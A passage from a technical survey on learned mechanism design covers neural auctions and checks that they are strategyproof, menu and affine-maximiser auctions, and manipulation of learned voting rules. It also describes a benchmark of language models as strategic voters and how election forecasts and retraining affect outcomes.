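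*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) applies this to bidders whose values are correlated, as when two dealers judge an antique by the same resale market. Myerson's optimal auction assumes independent values. With three or more correlated bidders, even finding an auction that gets close to the best revenue is NP-hard. A greedy rule that gives the item to whichever bidder adds the most expected revenue earns at least as much as any strategyproof auction of this kind could, but under this rule some winners would usually lose the item if they bid more.

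Guo and colleagues train a network with only two layers of 20 units to imitate the greedy rule. A network this small can't reproduce all the rule's fine detail, and often smooths away the violations. They then write the network as an integer program in which every bidder's bid is a variable, and solve for the largest increase that turns a winning bid into a losing one. If this increase is zero for every bidder and every possible replacement, the auction is strategyproof at every set of bids.

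If the answer isn't zero, the solver returns a counterexample, a set of bids at which raising a winning bid makes it lose. Counterexample-guided training then continues with a penalty for these violations. It resembles adversarial training but uses an exact search instead of a gradient search. Removing the known counterexamples can create new ones, so the designer has to rerun the check.

If violations remain, Guo and colleagues repair the auction while it runs. Once the bids are in, another integer program finds the highest bid with which the provisional winner would have lost. That bid becomes the winner's minimum price. It depends only on the other bids, so the winner can't influence it.

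With two bidders, the resulting auctions earned on average 0.26% less than the greedy rule's unattainable revenue, and a version of RegretNet that passed the same check earned 2.7% less. With five bidders, the gaps were 0.87% and 2.8%. On bids from eBay, an Ethereum market and a US electricity market, the resulting auctions had an average gap of 2.0%, compared with 22% for a second-price auction with the best reserve price. The eBay data came from only 13 auctions.

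Most of these auctions needed no counterexamples, because training again from a new random start was enough. Even in the hardest of the ordinary cases, more than half of the attempts passed the check. On two distributions that Guo and colleagues built to be difficult, the extra steps raised the best revenue over 100 attempts from 0.435 to 0.444 on one and from 0.452 to 0.463 on the other.

The check is still practical only for small networks. It took between 21 and 100 minutes for RegretNet with two layers of 50 units and five bidders. Guo and colleagues extend the method to several identical items when each bidder wants only one. Bidders who want several different items can misreport in ways that a rule about raising one bid doesn't cover.

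### A menu for one buyer

A designer can avoid checking the network by building an auction that is strategyproof whatever its parameters are. For a single buyer, a fixed menu does this. Take two items and these options:

| Option | Price | Worth to a buyer with values 0.9 and 0.4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Item 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 | −0.27 |
| Both items | 0.86 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

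The buyer reports its two values, and the auction picks the option with the highest utility according to the report. A truthful buyer gets both items and gains 0.44. If it claims that item 2 is worth only 0.1, the auction picks item 1 alone, and the buyer gains 0.23. No report can change a price or add an option. A false report can only make the auction pick a different option, and the auction already picks the best one for a truthful buyer.

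RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues presented alongside RegretNet, learns such a menu. The network held 1,000 options, each with a price and a probability of receiving each item. During training, a softmax blends the options so that revenue changes smoothly with the prices. The finished auction has to give the buyer the single best option, because a buyer facing the blend could exaggerate its values to get more of its favourite option.

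In principle, restricting the design to menus excludes no strategyproof auction for one buyer, according to *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023), if the menu may be infinitely long and the auction breaks ties suitably. After less than ten minutes of training, RochetNet's revenue was within 0.1% of the known optimum in all five settings Dütting and colleagues tried. With ten items it earned 3.459, compared with 3.461 for RegretNet, which had some regret.

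The guarantee also doesn't depend on the seller's data. If the seller misjudges how buyers' values are distributed, it will set poor prices and lose revenue, but reporting the truth will still be best for the buyer.

### Affine maximisers for several bidders

With several bidders, the auction can't let each one choose freely, because two of them may want the same item. An affine maximiser auction instead gives every possible outcome a score and picks the highest:

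score of outcome k = sum over bidders of (w_i × bidder i's reported value for k) + b_k

The weights w_i favour some bidders over others, and the boosts b_k favour some outcomes. Each bidder pays for the loss its presence causes the others. To find bidder i's payment, the auction takes the highest score any outcome could reach with i's value left out, subtracts the chosen outcome's score with i's value left out, and divides the difference by w_i.

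Suppose two bidders with weights of 1 value a single item at 0.9 and 0.6, and leaving the item unsold has a boost of 0.5. The three scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the first bidder wins. Without that bidder, the best score would be 0.6, so the winner pays 0.6. If the second bidder's value were 0.3, leaving the item unsold would be the best alternative, and the winner would pay 0.5. This is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5.

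To see why truth is optimal, multiply bidder i's utility by its weight. The result is

(score of the chosen outcome, using i's true value) − (best score with i's value left out)

Bidder i can't affect the second term. The first term is largest when the auction picks the outcome that scores highest under i's true value, which it does when i reports that value.

Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, used gradient descent to train both the boosts and the outcomes, which could include lotteries. The trained auctions are short enough to read. With two bidders and two items, training started from 4,096 random outcomes, but the trained auctions used at most ten.

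Affine maximisers can't represent every strategyproof auction, so this restriction can reduce revenue. With two bidders and two items, the trained auction earned 0.868 and RegretNet earned 0.878. With three bidders and ten items, the trained auction earned 5.345, RegretNet earned 5.541, and selling each item separately earned 5.31. With five bidders and ten items, the trained auction earned less than selling the items separately. Some of RegretNet's advantage may come from its regret, so the gaps of 1.1% and 3.5% may overstate the revenue lost to strategyproofness.

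### Menus for several bidders and many items

A menu can also work with several bidders if each bidder's menu depends only on the other bids. But two bidders may pick the same item. Drawing lots between them would break the guarantee, because a bidder's own bid affects the other's menu, and so could change what the other picks and the bidder's chance of getting the item.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) penalises such clashes during training, then removes any that remain by changing prices. For a grid of possible values, integer programs raise the price of any option that would clash until the bidder prefers, by a safety margin, one that doesn't. Because the menus can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring grid points, a large enough margin rules out clashes everywhere.

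The table compares revenue for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column shows the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, neither of which is strategyproof.

| Auction | Items sold separately | Affine maximiser | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |

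The GemNet paper gives a second figure for its revenue in the smallest auction, 0.898. On either figure, GemNet recovers some of the revenue that affine maximisers lose. The price changes require a lot of computation, though. Even for two bidders and two items, they meant solving 3,527 integer programs, at about a second each after several shortcuts, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

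*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) extended menus to one buyer and as many as 150 items, where the buyer's value for a bundle needn't equal the sum of their values for its items. With 150 items there are about 10^45 bundles, so a menu can't list a probability for each. BundleFlow makes each option a lottery over a few bundles and trains a network to choose which ones. Because the list is short, the auction can calculate the buyer's utility exactly, as the guarantee requires. With 50 to 150 items, it earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much revenue as simpler strategyproof menus. Extending it to several bidders remains an open problem, because GemNet's grid would have to cover every bidder's value for every bundle.

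Menus can also be used without payments. *MenuNet* (2026) uses them in matching markets with flexible quotas, such as assigning students to courses, and is strategyproof by construction.

### What the proofs leave out

All these proofs assume a particular form of utility. Suppose the two items on the earlier menu are a left and a right shoe, and the buyer values the pair at 1 and either shoe alone at 0. The auction asks for one value per item, so the buyer cannot answer accurately. Reporting 0 for each shoe gets it nothing, while reporting 0.5 for each gets it the pair for 0.86. A seller could avoid this by letting the buyer choose from the menu.

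The proofs also cover only cases where a single bidder changes its report. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 15 and 12, the bidder with a value of 12 could agree to stay out. The winner would then pay 10 instead of 12, and the two bidders could split the saving, although neither could have gained by changing its bid alone.

One person can also pose as two bidders. Take an affine maximiser with equal weights and no boosts that accepts bids on bundles. A rival bids 1 for a pair of items and nothing for either alone. Someone who values each item at 0.4 would lose with an honest bid. If they register twice and bid 1 for a different item under each name, their combined bids beat the rival's. If one name were removed, the best score would be 1, which is also what the other name's bid contributes to the chosen outcome, so each name pays nothing and the person gets both items free.

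A proof for one auction also doesn't cover a series of them. If the seller will refit its prices to past sales, a buyer facing a learned menu could turn down the pair at 0.86 today to get a lower price later, like the bidder who underbid in Abeille and colleagues' repeated auctions. Both the old and new menus would be strategyproof, but the buyer would have gained by misreporting under the old one.

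## Testing and training a learned voting rule against strategic ballots

Menus and affine maximisers use prices to keep bidders truthful. Most elections have no payments, so the designer can remove the incentive to misreport only through how the rule chooses the winner. With three or more candidates, almost no rule can remove that incentive.

### One ballot that changes the winner

Four voters rank three candidates. Two voters rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. The Borda rule gives a candidate 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. A and B get 6 points each, C gets none, and ties go to A.

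Suppose one of B's supporters submits B, C, A instead of B, A, C. A falls to 5 points and B wins with 6. The voter gets their favourite by pretending to prefer C, their least favourite, to A.

A ranking of three candidates can take only six forms, so an auditor can try them all for this voter while holding the other three ballots fixed:

| Ballot | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (honest) | 6 | 6 | 0 | A |
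| B, C, A | 5 | 6 | 1 | B |
| A, B, C | 7 | 5 | 0 | A |
| A, C, B | 7 | 4 | 1 | A |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 2 | A |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |

If the voter's utility is 1 for B, 0.7 for A and 0 for C, their regret is exactly 0.3. In a learned auction, a gradient search would have given only a lower bound on regret.

The trick can backfire if others use it too. If all four voters rank their favorite's main rival last, every candidate gets 4 points. If ties are broken by lot, C would then win a third of the time, although every voter likes C least.

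### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that nearly every voting rule has elections like this one. Their theorem covers any rule that

- takes a ranking from each voter and always names one winner, without using chance
- lets voters hold any ranking of the candidates
- gives at least three candidates some way to win.

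Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite of the possible winners, or manipulable, meaning that in some election a voter gains by misreporting.

The main step of one proof needs only two voters. Suppose the rule is strategyproof and the first voter honestly ranks X, Z, Y. Suppose also that, given this ballot, the second voter can make X or Y win but not Z. If the second voter ranks Z, Y, X, the winner is Y. But if the first voter had put Z at the top, both voters would have ranked Z first, and a strategyproof rule that ever elects Z must elect it in that case. The first voter prefers Z to Y, so they would have gained by misreporting their ranking, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof. The second voter must therefore be able to elect either anyone or only the first voter's favourite. The rest of the proof shows that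 the same one of these two cases holds for every ballot the first voter might submit, which makes one of the two voters a dictator.

Some voting rules are strategyproof when the number of candidates or the voters' preferences are restricted. With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal point, choosing the median ideal point is strategyproof, as in the example of three people reporting numbers to an operator. But a designer can seldom be sure that voters' preferences fit this pattern.

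Using chance doesn't help much in designing a strategyproof voting rule. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn rankings into a probability for each candidate. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over unilateral rules, in which only one voter can affect the result, and duple rules, in which only two fixed candidates can ever win. One such lottery draws a ballot at random and elects its top candidate. Another draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them.

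*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) finds that drawing a ballot is the best strategyproof rule for electing candidates with many first places, while drawing a pair is best for avoiding candidates with many last places. But drawing a pair can elect B or C even when every voter ranks A first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) restates the result that the random ballot, possibly with unequal chances for different voters, is the only strategyproof rule that always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first. If voters have equal chances, a candidate with 1% of first places wins 1% of the time, and a compromise candidate whom everyone ranks second never wins.

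Both theorems apply to every function from rankings to winners or probabilities, including a trained network with fixed parameters. Further training only replaces one such function with another, so the theorems still apply. But they don't determine how many elections contain a profitable misreport, how easily a voter could find it, or how much it would harm everyone else, and training can reduce all three. An and Du suggest treating manipulation as a security problem, in which the designer measures how often attacks succeed, trains the rule to lower that rate, and weighs the improvement against other aims such as welfare.

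### Which ballot changes count as small

The usual distance between two rankings, Kendall tau, is the number of pairs of candidates they order differently. The ballots B, A, C and B, C, A differ only in the order of A and C, so their distance is 1, the smallest possible for two different rankings. An auditor could copy the tests for image classifiers and let each voter change their ballot by a distance of at most 1. That test would find the manipulation in the four-voter election but would be poor in general.

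A test limited to ballots close to the voter's true ranking would miss larger misreports that take no more effort. Suppose there are five candidates and each place in a ranking is worth one point. A leads B by 2 points, the rest are far behind, and ties go to A. A voter who ranks them B, A, C, D, E can make B win by moving A to the bottom, which lowers A's score by 3 points. A test with a distance limit of one or two places would miss this, because A would still lead or win the tie.

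An adversary who wanted any change of winner would also count ballot changes that no voter wants to make. In the four-voter election, an A supporter who swaps A and B makes B win 7 to 5, defeating their own favourite.

For photos, a distance limit is a proxy for requiring that a person would still give the image the same label. Ballots have no comparable check. B, C, A is an honest ballot for someone who prefers C to A, and nobody can tell from the ballot whether its author does. A threat model for voters should therefore usually allow every valid ballot and instead specify what voters want, what they know and how many of them cooperate. A distance limit is more suitable for modelling accidental errors in filling in a ballot, or a committee whose members would notice a colleague's strange ranking. It can also provide starting points for a search, since only nine of the 3,628,800 possible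 rankings of ten candidates are at distance 1 from the honest one.

### How networks learn to choose a winner

Anil and Bao trained their voting networks on invented elections with 2 to 99 voters and, for most rules, up to 29 candidates. To teach a network an existing rule, they trained it to pick that rule's winner instead of the candidate with the highest welfare.

One of their architectures, DeepSets, uses the same small network to turn each ballot into a list of numbers. It then adds the lists, and a second network converts the total into a score for each candidate. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, shuffling the voters can't change the winner. Borda also turns each ballot into a list of points and adds the lists. Another architecture, the Set Transformer, also compares ballots with each other before combining them.

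DeepSets predicted the Borda winner 96% of the time and the Set Transformer 99%. Both did worse on rules based on one-on-one contests. For Copeland, which elects the candidate who wins the most such contests, their accuracy was 83% and 82%. Accuracy was higher on elections drawn from real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles, where the networks with voter symmetry predicted the right winner at least 96% of the time under every rule tested. Anil and Bao think the winners of their invented elections were harder to determine than those of most real ones.

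Anil and Bao removed elections with tied winners from the data for most of the rules they copied. The honest ballots in the four-voter election produce a tie, so a network trained this way to copy Borda would not have been trained on a case like it. Manipulation by a single voter depends on close results, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how such a network treats strategic ballots. Anil and Bao warn against relying on the networks before someone has analysed their worst cases.

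DeepSets and the Set Transformer treat voters alike but may still favour a candidate because of its position in the list. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) use a network that treats both voters and candidates alike. They represent an election as a graph with a node for each voter and each candidate, and link every voter to every candidate with an edge that carries the voter's score for that candidate. Each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours, using the same functions throughout the graph, so renaming the candidates only renames the outputs.

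This design also accepts any number of candidates. After training on elections with at most 50 voters and 10 candidates, the network copied Borda perfectly with 100 voters and 20 candidates. It copied plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, 92% of the time, but copied single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate, only 49% of the time.

The two symmetries can conflict with the need for a single winner. In the four-voter election, swapping the names A and B produces the same four ballots in a different order. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must give A and B the same result, so something else has to break the tie.

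### Right winners, wrong principles

A network can pick the right winner most of the time without having learned the principles behind the voting rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained three kinds of network to copy plurality, Borda and Copeland. They tested whether renaming the candidates changed the result, using 50 random renamings for each of 400 elections. One network copied plurality with 95.4% accuracy but passed all 50 tests in only 80.5% of elections, whereas plurality itself always passes. The two kinds of network that were not designed to ignore the order of the voters also often changed their answer when that order changed.

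The renaming test is stricter than the accuracy test, since a single inconsistent answer out of 50 counts as a failure. But a network that fails it can be gamed in ways that wouldn't work on the rule it copies. If the network favours one position in the candidate list, a campaign has a reason to seek that position. If the order of the ballots matters, voters may gain by submitting early or late. An auditor can test for both by shuffling the candidate list and the ballots and running the network again.

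Hornischer and Terzopoulou added copies of elections with the candidates renamed to the training data. Compared with training on the same number of new elections, this let networks reach similar accuracy with far fewer original elections, but it didn't reliably make them treat candidates symmetrically. Running the network on every renaming and averaging the answers guaranteed symmetry between candidates, but this requires 120 runs per election when there are five candidates.

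They also trained networks to satisfy principles rather than copy an existing rule. The tests covered the two symmetries and three other principles, such as electing any candidate who beats each rival one-on-one. The best network scored 87.6% on average, compared with 86.5% for Borda and 88.6% for Stable Voting, the best of 16 existing rules. Its choices differed from those of every existing rule in at least 9% of elections, so it had learned a new rule. None of the five principles concerns misreporting, so these scores don't show whether the network resists strategic voters.

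### Networks trained to cast dishonest ballots

The table for the four-voter election assumed that the auditor knew every ballot. Real voters know less, and a misreport they can't identify may do little harm. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested this by training more than 100,000 networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

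Each network cast the ballot of one voter. It received that voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, who would win each one-on-one contest, or who would win if everyone voted honestly. It then gave a probability for each possible ranking (720 with six candidates). For each training election, a program with access to all the ballots identified the rankings that would be best for the voter, and the network learned to choose one of them.

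Holliday and colleagues measured the voter's gain as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's most and least preferred candidates. By this measure, the B supporter in the four-voter election gains 0.3. They compared the networks with an ideal manipulator who sees everyone else's ballot and always submits the best possible one in response.

| Rule | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
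| Borda | Most points for position | Easily manipulated, even by small networks |
| Plurality | Most first places | Easily manipulated |
| Black's | The candidate who beats all others one-on-one, or the Borda winner if there is none | Shares much of Borda's weakness |
| Instant Runoff | Repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places | Resisted networks with limited information, but not the ideal manipulator |
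| Nanson | Repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores | Manipulable under two of three models of the electorate |
| Stable Voting | Narrows the Split Cycle winners using their largest winning margins | With six candidates, barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst one-on-one defeat is smallest | Among the most resistant |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest defeat in each cycle, then elects whoever is undefeated | Among the most resistant |

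Large networks that knew only who beat whom could gain from strategic ballots under all eight rules when voters' utilities were random, or when their rankings varied around a common one. Knowing the exact margins added little, except under Borda and Black's. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't gain under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. The ranking of the rules is therefore better established than the size of the gains, which depends on how voters' preferences are generated.

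The kind of information the networks had also mattered. With six candidates, counts of first-place votes helped little against any rule except plurality. Networks that knew who would win an honest election achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under Instant Runoff. The same information barely helped against Minimax and Split Cycle, and some networks did worse than if they had voted honestly.

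Some researchers have hoped that manipulation would be too hard for voters to compute. Deciding whether a Nanson election can be manipulated to elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet neural networks learned to manipulate it to a voter's benefit when there were only a few. Training a manipulator is therefore a more useful test of a learned rule than a hardness result. An auditor can apply the same method to a learned copy of one of these eight rules, but the copy can have weaknesses of its own, so the figures for the original rules don't carry over.

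### Training the rule together with its manipulators

Li and colleagues adapt the adversarial training used for classifiers to voters who each have their own aims. In these experiments, voters submit scores instead of rankings. The scores must fall within a fixed range or add up to a fixed total, so that no voter can outweigh the rest with a huge score. The voting network outputs a probability for each candidate. A strategy network generates the scores for strategic voters, who make up 20% of the electorate on average, while the others report their true utilities.

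The strategy network learns to raise each strategic voter's own expected utility:

sum over candidates j of p(j | voter i's ballot) × voter i's utility for j

During this step, the voting network's parameters stay fixed, and the gradient for each voter passes only through that voter's ballot. The strategy network therefore isn't rewarded for sacrificing one voter's interests to help another. The voting network is trained to raise expected welfare, calculated from all voters' true utilities.

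Li and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the strategic voters cast false ballots to get a winner they prefer, not simply to change the winner or reduce welfare. A voter whose favourite is already certain to win has nothing to gain from a false ballot. The method is therefore closer to what Ehrenberg and colleagues call strategic training, which prepares a model for opponents with particular incentives.

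To test the result, Li and colleagues froze the jointly trained voting network and trained a new strategy network against it. They compared this with a voting network that had learned only from honest ballots and then faced strategic voters in the same way. Training a new attacker is important because a rule may otherwise have adapted only to the one it met in training. They tested three levels of information:

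| What strategic voters know | How the frozen, jointly trained rule did |
|---|---|
| Their own utilities | Higher welfare than the honestly trained rule, and new attackers did no better than the original ones |
| Everyone's utilities | Resilient in six of nine combinations of dataset and welfare measure |
| The result if everyone voted honestly | Not consistently robust, and partly exploitable |

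The most encouraging result came from the first setting, where voters know little about each other. Strategic voters still gained something by misreporting, but joint training limited the damage. In some of the other combinations in the second setting, the rule trained on honest ballots gave higher welfare than the jointly trained one.

The third setting also casts some doubt on the second. Someone who knows the rule and everyone's utilities can work out the honest result, so telling them that result shouldn't make the rule easier to exploit. If it did, the strategy network in the second setting probably missed profitable ballots. Auction tests that used a weak search understated regret in the same way.

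When the voting network kept training alongside the strategic voters, welfare stayed high even in the third setting. Li and colleagues suggest this resembles an organisation that adjusts its rule after each election. The result is less reassuring for a rule that must stay fixed. The experiments also covered only separate elections, so no voter could cast a false ballot to influence a later version of the rule.

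The experiments also didn't test other shares of strategic voters, because computing power was limited, so the results may not hold if half the electorate is strategic. The strategy network has to learn one policy that works well on average, so an auditor who wants to know the most a voter could gain in a particular election should also search directly for that voter's best ballot, starting from the one the network suggests.

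### Language models as strategic voters

A voter could also ask a language model for a profitable ballot, and models may themselves vote when several of them have to agree on an answer. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 elections to test how well models find profitable ballots. Each election has five voters, three to five candidates and one of five voting rules. The model sees its assigned preferences, the rule and the other four ballots. A separate program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120, so the right answer is known. A profitable misreport exists in half of the elections.

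The benchmark separates three mistakes that a single score would combine. A model may vote honestly when a false ballot would have produced a better result, choose a false ballot that doesn't work when another would, or submit a false ballot when none could help. The benchmark also uses four versions of the instructions. One tells the model to vote honestly, another tells it to get the best result for the voter, a third stresses the civic value of honesty, and a fourth casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

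Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines but no results for language models. In elections where a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, a random ballot improves the voter's result 22% of the time overall, 13% under Borda and 30% under Instant Runoff. Holliday and colleagues found almost the reverse, with their networks manipulating Borda more easily than Instant Runoff. The findings are compatible because the benchmark includes only elections where a profitable misreport exists, while the networks had to recognise those elections from partial information. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's success rate with the random baseline for the same rule.

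### Exact counts, coalitions and the measure of harm

For small elections with ranked ballots, an auditor can replace these searches with a check of every possible combination of ballots. Twenty voters and three candidates allow 6^20 combinations, but only 53,130 of them are different if the network ignores the order of the voters. The auditor can run the network once on each and store the winners. Changing one ballot produces another combination on the list, so the auditor can find every profitable misreport by comparing stored winners. Some must exist if all three candidates can win, because a rule that treats voters alike has no dictator and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies. The check can still show whether training made manipulation rare, without the risk that a weak search missed some profitable misreports.

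Adding a fourth candidate raises the number of combinations to about 960 billion. Beyond that size, the auditor has to sample elections and check each one exactly. This estimates how often manipulation is possible but may miss the worst cases. Score ballots can't be listed at all. The integer programs that certify auction networks might provide a bound, but Li and colleagues' network uses softmax and other operations that those programs can't represent exactly.

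The stored winners can also be used to detect manipulation by groups, which a test of single ballots misses. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C and three rank B, A, C. Under Borda, A wins 11 to 10. If one B supporter puts A last, the scores are tied and A wins the tie-break. No single voter can gain, so everyone's regret is zero. But if two B supporters put A last, B wins 10 to 9. Holliday and colleagues leave coalitions for future work. Li and colleagues' strategic voters act at the same time, but each pursues its own gain, so the experiments don't test coordinated voting.

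Whether a successful manipulation does harm depends on the measure of welfare. Li and colleagues train separate networks for the sum of utilities, their product (called Nash welfare) and the utility of the least happy voter (called Rawlsian welfare). Suppose three voters have these utilities for two candidates:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Voter 2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Voter 3 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
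| Lowest utility | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A rule that maximises the lowest reported utility elects B. If voter 2 falsely reports a utility of 0 for B, A wins instead and voter 2's utility rises by 0.35. The lowest true utility, which the rule is meant to maximise, falls slightly, but the sum rises from 1.7 to 2.3 and the product more than doubles. An auditor should therefore report strategic voters' gains separately from the change in welfare, and calculate welfare by more than one measure.

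## When forecasts and retraining reshape group decisions

Majority voting between two candidates is strategyproof, so an auditor will find no false ballot that benefits the voter who casts it. But the result can still depend on more than voters' preferences, because a newspaper's forecast may lead some people to stay at home or switch sides. Testing a fixed rule also won't detect people who misreport their preferences to influence the version the operator later retrains. To find either problem, the auditor has to test how people respond to forecasts and how their reports change the retrained rule.

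### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a candidate gets 45% of the vote if the published forecast is below half and 55% otherwise, because some voters like to back a winner. Forecasts of 45% and 55% would then both be accurate. A pollster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even though the choice decides the election.

If some voters prefer to help the underdog, the candidate might instead get 55% after a forecast below half and 45% otherwise, so no forecast is accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani) and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls showed that an accurate public forecast always exists if the result changes continuously with the forecast. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above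 a forecast of 100%, so if it never jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

If the result in the underdog example falls steadily from 55% to 45% as the forecast rises from 48% to 52%, a forecast of 50% becomes accurate, but a pollster may not find it by trial and error. A pollster who starts at 50.5% and keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast gets 48.75%, then 53.1%, and then results that alternate between 45% and 55%. If the result in the bandwagon example rises steadily over the same range of forecasts, 50% becomes a third accurate forecast, but a pollster who follows the same procedure from 50.5% ends up at 55%. By Perdomo and colleagues' definition, all these accurate forecasts are performatively stable, whether or not republishing leads to them.

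A pollster can know that an accurate forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that calculating it requires knowing how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast, and that the result can differ with each degree of belief. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

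*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that rewarding accuracy may not produce a self-confirming probability forecast either, even with scoring rules that normally reward honesty. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 30% plus half the published chance. A forecast of 60% is self-confirming and has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance only to 80%, but its average squared error is 0.20 because the result is easier to predict.

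### How much polls change elections

The evidence that forecasts affect turnout is fairly good. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds of an election game. Voting cost $1, and each player won or lost $2 depending on whether their team won. The researchers assigned the forecasts at random. When a team's forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower, and at 40 points it was 6.9 points lower. Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect.

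A forecast's format matters because people misread probabilities. In a separate survey of 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues described the same hypothetical race either as a projected vote share of 55% or as an 87% chance of winning. People shown the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those shown the probability expected 64.6%.

Some field evidence is consistent with the results of the $1 game, even though the game leaves out civic duty and queues at polling stations. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also cite experiments in which phone calls about a close race raised turnout but postcards did not, perhaps because many people never read the postcards. Bursztyn and colleagues studied Swiss referendums and found that turnout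 rose sharply after the release of a poll showing a closer race, especially where newspapers covered the polls heavily.

It is less clear which side gains. In the Swiss data, close polls raised the underdog's share of the vote. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which early rankings gave front-runners a lasting advantage in local and national elections, partly by influencing which candidates stayed in the race. The Conversation's *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it performs at the election?* (2024) describes the evidence for a bandwagon effect as thin. So an auditor can't assume either that people will follow a forecast or that they will react against it.

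*Does Providing Polling Information Affect Citizens' Engagement and Vote Choices?* gives some support for the jump at half in the bandwagon example. It finds that voters react too strongly to whether a party is just winning or just losing a poll. But two accurate forecasts can name different winners only if the effect is large compared with the candidate's lead. If being forecast to win adds one point to a candidate's share and being forecast to lose takes one away, the candidate would otherwise have to get between 49% and 51%. The size of the effect may also depend on how the poll is presented. Krause and Gahn (2024), in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, argue that reporting a poll's margin of error can change how people vote.

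### Forecasting who will contribute

When two forecasts would both come true, one may leave everyone better off. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study this in a collective-risk game, which stands for problems such as containing an epidemic or preventing dangerous climate change. Each person starts with an amount B and can contribute a fraction c of it. If enough of the group contributes, everyone keeps the rest. If not, everyone risks losing B with probability r. The average payoffs are

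- for someone who doesn't contribute: B if the group succeeds, and (1 − r) × B if it fails
- for a contributor: c × B less in either case.

Suppose B is 10, c is 0.3 and r is 0.5, and a group of three needs two contributors. If exactly one of the other two contributes, contributing raises a person's payoff from 5 to 7. Otherwise, contributing costs them 3 and doesn't change whether the group has enough contributors. A person who is unsure what the others will do should contribute if the chance that exactly one of them contributes is above c/r, which is 60%.

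A forecaster publishes a prediction for each person, and everyone believes it:

| Forecast | Who then contributes | Correct predictions | Group succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B will contribute | A and B | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Nobody will | Nobody | 3 of 3 | No |
| Only A will | B and C | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Everyone will | Nobody | 0 of 3 | No |

The first two forecasts are equally accurate, but the group's total payoff is 24 after the first and 15 after the second. The third forecast is wrong about every person but still leads to success, because B and C each think they are the last contributor needed.

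### Why retraining for accuracy tends to end badly

Suppose the forecaster starts with an arbitrary forecast and then always predicts that people will do what they did last time. This is repeated risk minimisation, the retraining procedure that Perdomo and colleagues studied. Góis and colleagues prove that if everyone belongs to one group, success requires more than one contributor, and everyone fully believes the forecasts, the number of contributors settles within two steps. The chance that it settles at zero is at least 1 minus a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of people.

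The proof follows what happens after each possible forecast. Take 100 people who need 50 contributors.

1. If the forecast names exactly 50 contributors, each of them sees 49 others and contributes, while everyone else sees 50 and doesn't. The forecast comes true and stays the same.
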